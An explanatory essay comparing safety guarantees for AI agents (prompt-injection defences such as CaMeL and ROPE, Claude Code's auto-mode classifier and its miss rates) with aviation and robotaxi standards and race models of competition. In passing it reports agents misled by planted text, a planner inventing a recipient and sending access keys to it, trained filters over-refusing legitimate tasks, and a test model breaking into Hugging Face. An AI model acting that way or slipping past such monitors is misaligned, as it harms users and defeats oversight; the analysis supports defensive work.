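Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, tested eleven defences on AgentDyn with four models. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of them. It writes its program before the agent has read the checkout page, so the program cannot include a step that only that page reveals. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 46.7% of the tasks undefended and 18.3% with DRIFT, a defence that starts from a fixed plan but allows some changes.

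ROPE, the paper's own system, completed 36.7% of tasks, and attacks succeeded against it in only 0.3% of cases. It restricts particular values the agent uses, not the agent's plan. Someone first lists the tool settings that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. For each new task, a model that sees only the user's request and account details decides which sources may supply each of those values. The agent can then read any source and plan as it goes. Before any consequential action, a simple check that uses no model confirms that each restricted value appears in a permitted source, which can be the request, a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or the user's own records.

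In one task, the user wants the agent to download a document Lily linked to in an email and then email her a summary. DRIFT guessed Lily's address when it drew up its plan, then blocked the real one because it didn't match. ROPE allowed the real address because the user had named Lily and the mail system had verified the sender.

ROPE loses less work partly because its guarantee is weaker. It controls where guarded values come from but not which actions the agent chooses, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that planted text could still push the agent into an inappropriate action that uses only permitted values. Some settings, such as the wording of an email, are not restricted. The check also rejects a correct value that the agent worked out itself if that value appears in no permitted source.

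Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a harder case, because the next click depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents by having the privileged model write a program with a branch for everything that might appear, such as a cookie banner or a window that is already open. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. About half of each program was fallback code that a given run never used.

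The restricted agent reportedly keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks that an unrestricted agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do. The restricted agent solved 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, on the first. The 57% figure is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt worked, and if failed attempts do no lasting harm.

Writing the whole plan at once saves computation. The CaMeL version processed 1.88 times as much text as an undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES, which consults the planner again at every step, processed 29.6 times as much for similar results.

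### What the guarantee leaves out

The strict designs guarantee that nothing an attacker writes can make the agent take an action the policies forbid. Costa and colleagues found that no attack in AgentDojo succeeded with the policies switched on. The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the user, the tools and the planning model are trustworthy. Under those assumptions it holds in the worst case, including against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

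The guarantee covers only actions. The quarantined model can still write a misleading summary of misleading text, and the system will deliver it to the right person through a permitted tool. The guarantee does not protect a user who then makes a bad decision. Foerster and colleagues found a similar gap in what appears on screen, where a false display can make the program take the wrong one of its own branches.

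Kolluri and colleagues note that the guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes, such as misunderstanding the request or making something up. An agent could pay the wrong person from the user's own contacts, and the payment would still pass every label check.

A restriction can even cause such a mistake. Ma and colleagues describe a test of PFI, another defence that hides untrusted text from its planner. The user asked the agent to send some access keys to Alice Miller and said her address was in the inbox. Because PFI had hidden the addresses in the inbox, the planner made one up and sent the keys to it.

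These designs also don't guarantee that the agent will do its job. An agent that does nothing breaks no policy, just as the driver who stays at A is never stranded. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check for this to CaMeL. Before the program runs, their tool turns it into a finite set of states and examines every path through them. It can then enforce rules like "every ticket the agent opens must end up resolved or passed on", which has the same form as the requirement on a strong plan. In a test about computer security incidents, their tool caught all seven faulty programs and a simplified CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the result is weak evidence of how often such faults occur.

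Even this check establishes only that the program will call the tool that resolves the ticket, not that the call will work. It can also reject safe programs, because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times and treats any value of doubtful origin as untrusted.

### Classifiers and tired users

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on its user's computer, and for a long time it asked for approval before each risky one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, a classifier, which is a model that decides which actions to allow and which to block. Reading files and editing the user's own project need no check. For everything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so neither can mislead it.

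The classifier has a quick first stage that flags anything that looks doubtful and a slower second stage that reasons about what the first flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real ones) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about twenty but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

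False alarms do little damage here because a blocked agent can recover by looking for another way to do the job. The system calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But a dangerous action that gets through may be impossible to undo.

In August 2026 Anthropic made this mode the default for most of its individual subscribers. Its main argument was that human approval had come to provide almost no protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the requests they see. The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty requests.

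This is a company's study of its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers would probably check a command more carefully if it could delete their own work. Even so, a two-thirds drop in the catch rate over a session is hard to attribute to the setting alone.

An 11% miss rate falls far short of a guarantee, especially over many commands. Anthropic says that the classifier "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It has also made some kinds of action impossible to approve in this mode, such as sending secrets outside the company, but the classifier still has to recognise such an action when it occurs.

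The company also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, in a test run by an outside firm. If the attempts were independent, the formula for trials without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If repeats of a scenario tend to turn out the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 trials, and the bound rises to about 4%. The classifier also can't explain much of the result, since attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it.

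The tester study also matters for designs with guarantees, because they rely on human approval when a policy blocks something useful. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person would approve the right actions and stop the wrong ones. The plain agent in their comparison needed 52 approvals, and a user who clicks through all of them has little security. PRUDENTIA needed about seven, and people who see few requests are more likely to read them.

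OpenAI offers an optional Lockdown Mode that restricts ChatGPT by design, announced on 13 February 2026 according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The mode switches off some tools and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request can carry private data out, but the user can't browse the current web. OpenAI describes the mode as "not necessary for most users" in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*.

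### When a trained model refuses

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions. A cautious planner refuses when it finds no safe plan, but a trained model refuses because a request resembles those it was trained to refuse. The model may therefore refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal, and accept harmful ones it doesn't recognise.

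A count of refusals can also mislead, because a refusal that cites only missing tools is no evidence of what the model would do if it had them. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals by the reason the model gives. Given harmful requests framed as agent tasks, Qwen3-8B cited both the harm and its lack of the necessary tools in 12.4% of cases, and only the missing tools in another 1.1%.

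AgentDyn measures how much harmless work an agent can lose to a trained filter. ProtectAI and PIGuard are models trained to spot planted instructions in what an agent reads. Li and colleagues found that these models could not reliably tell malicious instructions from helpful ones, such as a request to log in. In tests by Ma and colleagues, agents using either filter completed at most about 15% of tasks when not under attack. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% without a filter, so it lost roughly two-thirds or more of its useful work.

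A third filter, PromptGuard2, let the agents keep most of their useful work, but in some tests more than 46% of attacks succeeded. The agents lost far less work with ROPE's fixed check than with the first two filters. ROPE's check can also guarantee that no guarded value comes only from text an attacker could have written, while none of the three filters can guarantee anything similar.

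## How aviation and self-driving cars set their safety standards

Airlines and robotaxi companies carry passengers without waiting for machines that are safe in every situation. Regulators permit airliners a tiny probability of disaster and also impose one worst-case requirement. The standards for driverless cars are vaguer, and companies choose many of the numbers themselves.

### One in a billion, and no single failure

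The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades failures in the systems of large aeroplanes by severity. A catastrophic failure is one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September 2024, every such failure must be "extremely improbable" and must "not result from a single failure".

The rule gives no number for "extremely improbable", but the accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts the limit at around one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is looser for less severe failures, at around one in ten million for those that could kill or seriously injure a few people and around one in 100,000 for those that injure people or significantly reduce safety margins.

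The single-failure requirement is the fault-tolerance standard with *n* = 1. Designers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. Even if a part fails only once in a trillion hours, a thousandth of the rate the numerical limit allows, the plane may not depend on it alone. The numerical limit covers combinations of failures.

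Suppose an aircraft has two pumps but needs only one, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on a one-hour flight about once in ten billion flights, well within the limit. But if dirty fluid stops both pumps together once in ten million hours, the risk is a hundred times the limit. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Contaminated fluid is on its list of common causes to check for.

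A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. If mechanics inspect the second pump every 100 hours, the chance that it is already broken can reach one in 1,000. The chance of losing both pumps in any hour is then up to one in 100 million, ten times the limit. Inspecting the pump every ten hours brings the risk down to the limit. The 2024 rule added a separate restriction on such pairs of failures when the first could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding another backup is impractical, that the probability of the hidden failure is at most one in 1,000, and that the remaining risk after that failure is still "remote", or about one in 100,000 per hour.

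The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. It concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should happen less than once in ten million hours. Checking that total for every hazard at once was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and limited each to less than one in a billion flight hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because the safety record under them has been acceptable.

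A limit on the probability of each catastrophic failure bounds an aircraft's total risk only if someone also counts the possible failures. Suppose all the aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours in total. One possible failure exactly at the limit would have about a 10% chance of ever happening, and a hundred different failures at the limit would cause about ten disasters. Most failures on a real aircraft are presumably well below the limit, and the FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

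Nobody can confirm a rate this low by testing, because the bound for trials without a failure would require about three billion flight hours. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from component reliability, but the FAA does not accept the calculation as sufficient when experience indicates that the failure can happen. For emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA could not define scenarios with meaningful probabilities, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests.

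Engineers may leave a failure out of their analysis if it is so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude it would not happen. The FAA forbids them to use probabilities to make that case. This is one way to decide which outcomes to leave out of a model, by relying on engineering judgement that regulators can question.

Regulators thus chose the standard, and manufacturers had some influence over its details. When the FAA proposed the new rule in 2022, almost every organisation that commented asked it to match the European rules more closely, because companies that sell aircraft in both places must satisfy both regulators. The FAA moved closer to the European text. A manufacturer cannot gain an advantage by leaving out the second pump, since its rivals' aircraft must pass the same test.

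### A warning system built on probabilities

The system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision has moved further toward using probabilities. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS works. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass. If both the time and the distance are small, it calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation.

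These fixed rules give no worst-case guarantee. If pilots may do anything, no advice can guarantee that two aircraft miss each other. TCAS can predict whether they will miss because it assumes one particular response, but pilots do not always respond that way. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, but the pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The aircraft hit another whose pilot was following TCAS.

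The replacement, ACAS X, comes from a Markov decision process with as many as ten million states, which describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. The model includes a range of pilot delays. Its designers assign a large penalty to a near-collision, a small penalty to each alert, and further penalties to changing the advice midway. A computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision, as a planner does when it looks for a strong plan, but averages over the outcomes of each action. The calculation takes about ten minutes and produces a table of the best action in every state, which the aircraft's system checks once a second.

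The ratio between the penalties for a near-collision and for an alert determines how cautious ACAS X is. If the penalty for a near-collision is 10,000 times the penalty for an alert, and nothing else matters, the system should alert as soon as doing so lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one in 10,000. Sometimes it is better to wait when two aircraft are at almost the same height, because a short delay may show which one will end up higher and keep the system from giving advice it would have to reverse.

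In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that an early version of ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. About 9% of the near-collisions that would have happened without any system still happened with TCAS, compared with about 5% with ACAS X. But ACAS X gave 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because its model did not include such approaches. As critics of probabilistic standards would expect, optimising for the average case exposed the system to an error in its model, although this error caused nuisance alerts rather than danger.

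The European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL later compared a more mature version, ACAS Xa, with TCAS on simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours (*European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report*, 2022).

| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Safety when pilots follow the advice | 16% to 24% better |
| Safety when one pilot ignores it | About 47% better |
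| Instructions to pilots | About 60% fewer |
| Very close encounters that trigger an instruction | 85%, against 97% for TCAS |
| Safety between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, both aircraft equipped | Slightly worse |

The biggest gain comes when a pilot disobeys an instruction, as one did over Überlingen, where TCAS failed to prevent a collision. In the fourth row, the encounters without an instruction all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety. The last row does show a loss in safety, so a regulator who insisted that the new system be at least as safe at every altitude would have had to reject it. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting it because the loss was at most about a tenth of the overall gain.

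Fewer alerts also have commercial value. According to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, planned changes to European and American airspace would let aircraft fly closer together, and TCAS would then give too many unnecessary alerts. Regulators approved the probabilistic design of ACAS Xa after comparing it with TCAS, but operators don't have to install it. A European Union regulation (2025), which took effect on 10 March 2025 according to FlightGlobal, lets large turbine-powered aeroplanes carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS.

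### How far behind should a car drive?

Cars are much closer together than aircraft, and their manufacturers cannot control what other drivers do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a worst-case standard for self-driving cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

They argue against purely statistical standards by starting from the death rate among human drivers, roughly one per million hours. They expect the public to demand that driverless cars be about a thousand times safer, which means one death per billion hours, the same figure that aviation uses for a single catastrophic failure. Demonstrating this by driving would take on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. The company would also have to start again whenever it changed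 the software, because the evidence would concern the old version. Simulated miles are cheaper, but they are reliable evidence only to the extent that the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

The demand for a thousandfold improvement is debatable. A car ten times as safe as a human driver would save many lives, and testers could demonstrate that level of safety with far fewer miles. The argument about software updates applies to this weaker target too.

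RSS also gives up on preventing every crash, since a car boxed in by others on a motorway can't avoid one that swerves into it. The car must instead never cause a crash. The paper turns this into rules about matters such as cutting in, giving way and driving where the view is blocked, and the simplest is the rule for following another car. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind may accelerate as hard as it can during its response time, and then has to brake at no less than some agreed rate. The gap must be large enough to prevent a collision even then:

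d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b_r is the least braking it is guaranteed to apply afterward, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

In an illustrative case, two cars travel one behind the other at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The front car brakes at 8 m/s², while the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² for one second before it starts to brake. In that second the rear car covers 31.5 metres and reaches 33 m/s. If it then brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs another 136 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56 metres, so the gap has to be about 111 metres. If the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 68 metres and a gap of about 43 metres is enough.

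The gap determines how many cars a lane can carry. With cars five metres long, the number passing each hour is 3,600 × 30 / (d + 5):

| Rear car's assumed braking | Gap | Time to cover the gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 111 m | 3.7 s | 930 |
| 6 m/s² | 66 m | 2.2 s | 1,520 |
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1.4 s | 2,240 |

All three gaps come with a worst-case guarantee, but a single assumption about braking lets one lane carry 2.4 times as many cars as another. If the brakes always manage 8 m/s², the extra 68 metres in the first row are unnecessary. On a wet road the brakes may not manage that, and the shorter gap is no longer guaranteed to be safe. A car that measured its grip could adjust the gap as conditions changed. Cutting the response time to half a second would also shorten the first gap from 111 to about 83 metres without weakening the guarantee.

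The lane figures assume that every car keeps the same distance. A single cautious car would barely affect a motorway's capacity, but drivers in the next lane would move into the 111-metre gap in front of it. Each time, the cautious car would have to drop back to restore the gap.

The guarantee also holds only if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. If that car hits a fallen tree and stops dead, a car following at 111 metres and braking at 4 m/s² will hit it, because it needs about 168 metres to stop. Leaving that much room would cut the lane's capacity to about 630 cars an hour. RSS guards against the worst behaviour its designers consider reasonable, so their judgement of what is reasonable plays much of the role that probabilities play in other standards.

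Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the values for regulators to set. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for the assumptions about other road users in models of this kind. It lists the quantities that need an assumption, such as how hard another car might brake, but doesn't set their values.

### Legal standards without numbers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

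Another common phrase is "absence of unreasonable risk". It comes from ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in cars, which defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, uses the phrase to describe the condition its system must meet before release. American federal law similarly defines vehicle safety as protection from "unreasonable risk", but the government does not approve new cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can seek a recall afterwards.

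United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane. It forbids them to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This standard resembles RSS, which guards against a reasonable worst case.

A company could satisfy the British and American standards with evidence about probabilities, a proof based on rules like RSS, or both. The standards have no equivalent of aviation's limit of one in a billion, and no general ban on designs in which a single failure can kill. So each company decides how large a gap its cars should keep, subject to what regulators, courts and customers will tolerate.

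### Assertive robotaxis and their crash record

Waymo has used some of that freedom to make its cars less timid. In late 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its robotaxis in San Francisco had started to drive like New York cab drivers. Chris Ludwick, who manages Waymo's product, said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", which was necessary to expand the service in such a busy city. His statement gives a commercial reason for the change, but the evidence for it is mostly what riders and other drivers noticed. Their observations don't show how much the cars shortened their gaps, if at all, or whether each new manoeuvre added any risk.

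An assertive car can also be safer than a hesitant one. A car that stops for no obvious reason may surprise the driver behind, and the robot in the cafeteria was safer when its planner predicted that people would make room. We can find out which effect is larger only by measuring outcomes.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Compared with the human benchmark, they had been in 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The comparison counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

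The data show no rise in crashes from more assertive driving, but a cumulative figure changes slowly. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had reported the same 82% reduction over 220 million miles. If the reduction had shrunk to 72% in the newest 50 million miles, the overall figure would have fallen only to 80%. Comparing crash rates before and after each major software change would be more informative.

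The two percentages also rest on very different amounts of evidence. The 82% figure represents 841 avoided injury crashes, since the cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had over 1,000. For serious injuries, Waymo reported a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer crashes, by the end of March 2026. That implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

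Waymo uses benchmarks for surface streets, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results are therefore weak evidence about safety on motorways, where the following distances discussed above matter most. The benchmark is also an average driver, while the British legal standard is a careful one. If careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as average drivers, Waymo's cars have 64% fewer than careful drivers, which would still meet the British standard comfortably.

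Deaths are too rare to support a similar comparison. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would have about three in 270 million miles. That distance is less than 1% of the 30 billion miles Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but it cannot yet show what RSS was meant to make provable.

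A fleet with a good average safety record can still repeat a dangerous error. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and by the end of 2025 the Austin school district had counted about 20 cases in which a Waymo car drove past one. Nobody was hurt, so the injury figures did not reflect these cases. But every car in the fleet ran the same program, and the error could have killed a child stepping out from behind a bus. Waymo recalled the software that December.

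## Whether competition pushes agents toward probabilistic standards

Aircraft makers all answer to the same safety rules. Robotaxi companies have more freedom, and the developers of AI agents have more still, since they write most of their own safety rules. A common argument predicts that competition will lead them to lower their standards. It has four premises:

1. An agent with a worst-case guarantee does visibly worse on the things buyers measure.
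2. The harm that the guarantee prevents is rare, comes late or falls on other people, so buyers give it little weight.
3. A developer can relax its standard without paying for the harm through liability, regulation or a lost reputation.
4. Guarantees do not get cheap fast enough to close the gap.

If all four are true, careful developers lose customers until they relax too, and deployed agents drift toward weaker standards.

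### When the careless agent sells better

A single inequality can express the whole argument. Suppose an agent without a guarantee is worth g more per task than an agent with one, but causes a harm of size H with probability p. The buyer takes a share b of the expected harm into account. The developer expects to pay a share d of it and adds that to the price. The buyer then prefers the agent without a guarantee when

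g > (b + d) × p × H

If the gap g is 10 cents per task and the careless agent has a one-in-100,000 chance per task of causing $50,000 of damage, the expected harm is 50 cents per task. If the buyer counts 10% of that harm and the developer pays 5%, the two shares add up to 7.5 cents. This is less than the gap, so the careless agent wins, even though each task does 40 cents more harm than the gap is worth. The guaranteed agent would win if the developer had to pay 20%, which would raise the total to 15 cents, or if the gap shrank to 5 cents.

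Dropping a guarantee is sometimes the right choice. If an agent without the guarantee had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing $50,000 of harm, the expected harm would be half a cent, and paying 10 cents to avoid it would be a waste, whoever bore the damage. Competition leads to a bad result only when the guarantee costs more than the expected harm that the buyer and developer take into account but less than the total expected harm.

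### Three places to end up

"Weaker standards" can mean a stated probability target, like the one in aviation. It can also mean that a developer tolerates an unstated risk, releasing an agent once it seems safe enough and finding out the failure rate later, or that nobody checks at all.

Competition alone does not favour the stated target, because testing whether an agent meets it is expensive. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, a developer needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. At a dollar per trial, testing each new version costs about $300,000. If the developer publishes the figure, customers also learn that failures happen, and an injured person's lawyer can quote it.

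A rival who publishes nothing avoids these costs, and buyers will have trouble telling the two products apart. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing a buyer's first 100 without a failure. Buyers do notice an agent that fails every day, so the market enforces a rough standard for common failures. For rare failures, the four premises imply that a developer will leave the risk unstated unless somebody with power over the developer asks for a number.

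### Whether buyers see the loss

The measured losses from guarantees vary too much to support the first premise as a general rule. With GPT-4o, policies and hidden text kept the FIDES agent from completing a large share of its tasks, while PRUDENTIA with GPT-5 lost much less. Some shielded learners earned more than unshielded ones. The premise is most plausible when the task depends on text an attacker could have written, or when the safe route takes longer than the deadline allows.

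Buyers may also pay for safety through higher prices. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. If compute made up half the price of a service and the developer monitored all of it, the price would have to rise by about 10%. Yet this monitoring does not guarantee safety, because it is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something suspicious, and the damage may be done by then.

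Some sellers seem to expect buyers to value restraint. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft code for Microsoft's own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. On a benchmark that counts completed tasks, it would score below a rival that worked around them.

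Microsoft sells largely to organisations, and an organisation whose agent ignores its access rules bears much of the harm itself, so its b in the inequality is large. But Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Training a model on a rule also doesn't guarantee that it will follow the rule, just as trained filters still miss some cases.

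### Harm outside the sale

Buyers have little reason to consider harm to strangers. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities. The model had no buyers yet, so no customer's choice could have prevented the break-in.

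*To regulate or not* (2019) presents a mathematical model of a race between developers, in which safe developers pay for precautions and unsafe ones skip them and move faster. An unsafe developer bears the risk of a setback that wipes out its gains. In a simplified version, suppose that moving twice as fast earns twice as much and that precautions cost nothing. Cutting corners then has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of losing everything is below one half. If the loss fell entirely on others, cutting corners would always have the higher payoff.

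The second premise is therefore weak when an agent might delete its owner's files, but strong when it might help a criminal attack somebody else. It is strongest when the agent might cause a catastrophe, which would affect everyone, including the customers of careful developers.

### Racing to be first

Developers also compete to reach new capabilities first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

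A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 for a team that does not mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters more than risk-taking.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all n teams choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning is worth es more than losing, because the team gets s on average when it wins and (1 − e)s when a rival does. The cut also makes the team's own AI less safe by δ, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, at es/μ = 1/n, so

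s = μ / (n × e), or 1 if that is larger

More teams make the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being reckless, while the gain from recklessness stays the same. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but five teams choose s = 0.4, a 60% chance of disaster.

The calculation changes if every team can see the others' capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety level s. The second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and gains by doing so if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win, where e is the level of enmity. The leader can prevent this by keeping s at or below Δ/e, so a larger lead allows more safety. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.6.

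The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from these assumptions when μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In these examples, any knowledge is more dangerous than none, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble. But full knowledge is slightly safer than knowing only one's own position, so Armstrong and colleagues' summary, that more knowledge brings more danger, is not strictly true.

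### How far the race models apply

The percentages describe the model and are not forecasts. In the model, every bit of safety slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, a reader objected that an AI needs some safety to be effective at all. The objection is a good one for commercial agents, since an agent that ignores instructions is both dangerous and a bad product.

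The model also has a single prize and a single choice, whereas several agent developers can sell at once and revise their decisions every few weeks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose over time how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and do not race if it is high enough. It is harder for them to keep to a slow pace when their capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither can tell whether the other has sped up.

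This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that ignorance is the safest condition. Their teams choose only once, so seeing a rival ahead only tempts a team to take more risk, whereas firms that compete over many rounds have a reason to hold back when they see a rival doing so. Developers who publish their capabilities could therefore make the race either safer or more dangerous, and the repeated version looks closer to the actual market.

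The two kinds of model agree on the effect of adding competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

Human players behave somewhat as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a game against an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to the opponent's last move. Risk preference alone did not explain the choices. Laboratory players have no customers, lawyers or regulator, so the experiment is better evidence about the temptation to develop unsafely than about how companies respond to it.

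### When cheaper compute makes agents safer

Guarantees and safeguards take computing power, but cheaper computing makes them affordable only in some cases. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Trager et al., 2023) shows this for developers who divide resources between safety and performance, when better performance makes a system harder to keep safe. Cheaper computing raises spending on both, so the result depends on which of the two grows faster.

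In a simple model of this type, performance is P = Xᵇ, where X is the compute spent on it, and safety is Yᵃ / Pᵗ, where Y is the compute spent on safety. If the price of compute halves and the developer doubles both X and Y, safety changes by a factor of 2^(a − tb). With b = t = 1, safety falls by about 29% if a = 0.5 and rises by about 41% if a = 1.5.

Trager and colleagues model a single period and mention several periods as an extension. They also suggest studying contracts that give a developer a discount on compute in return for committing to a certain level of safety. Such a contract would reward a stated standard, which a price cut alone does not.

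### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Developers' own safety policies contain direct evidence that competition affects their standards. These policies govern whether a company trains or releases a model, so they are broader than a guarantee about an agent's actions. But some early rules were similarly strict, requiring the company to stop if it could not meet a condition.

Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy was a rule of this kind. It listed levels of capability and the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each, and it committed the company to pause if it could not provide them (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

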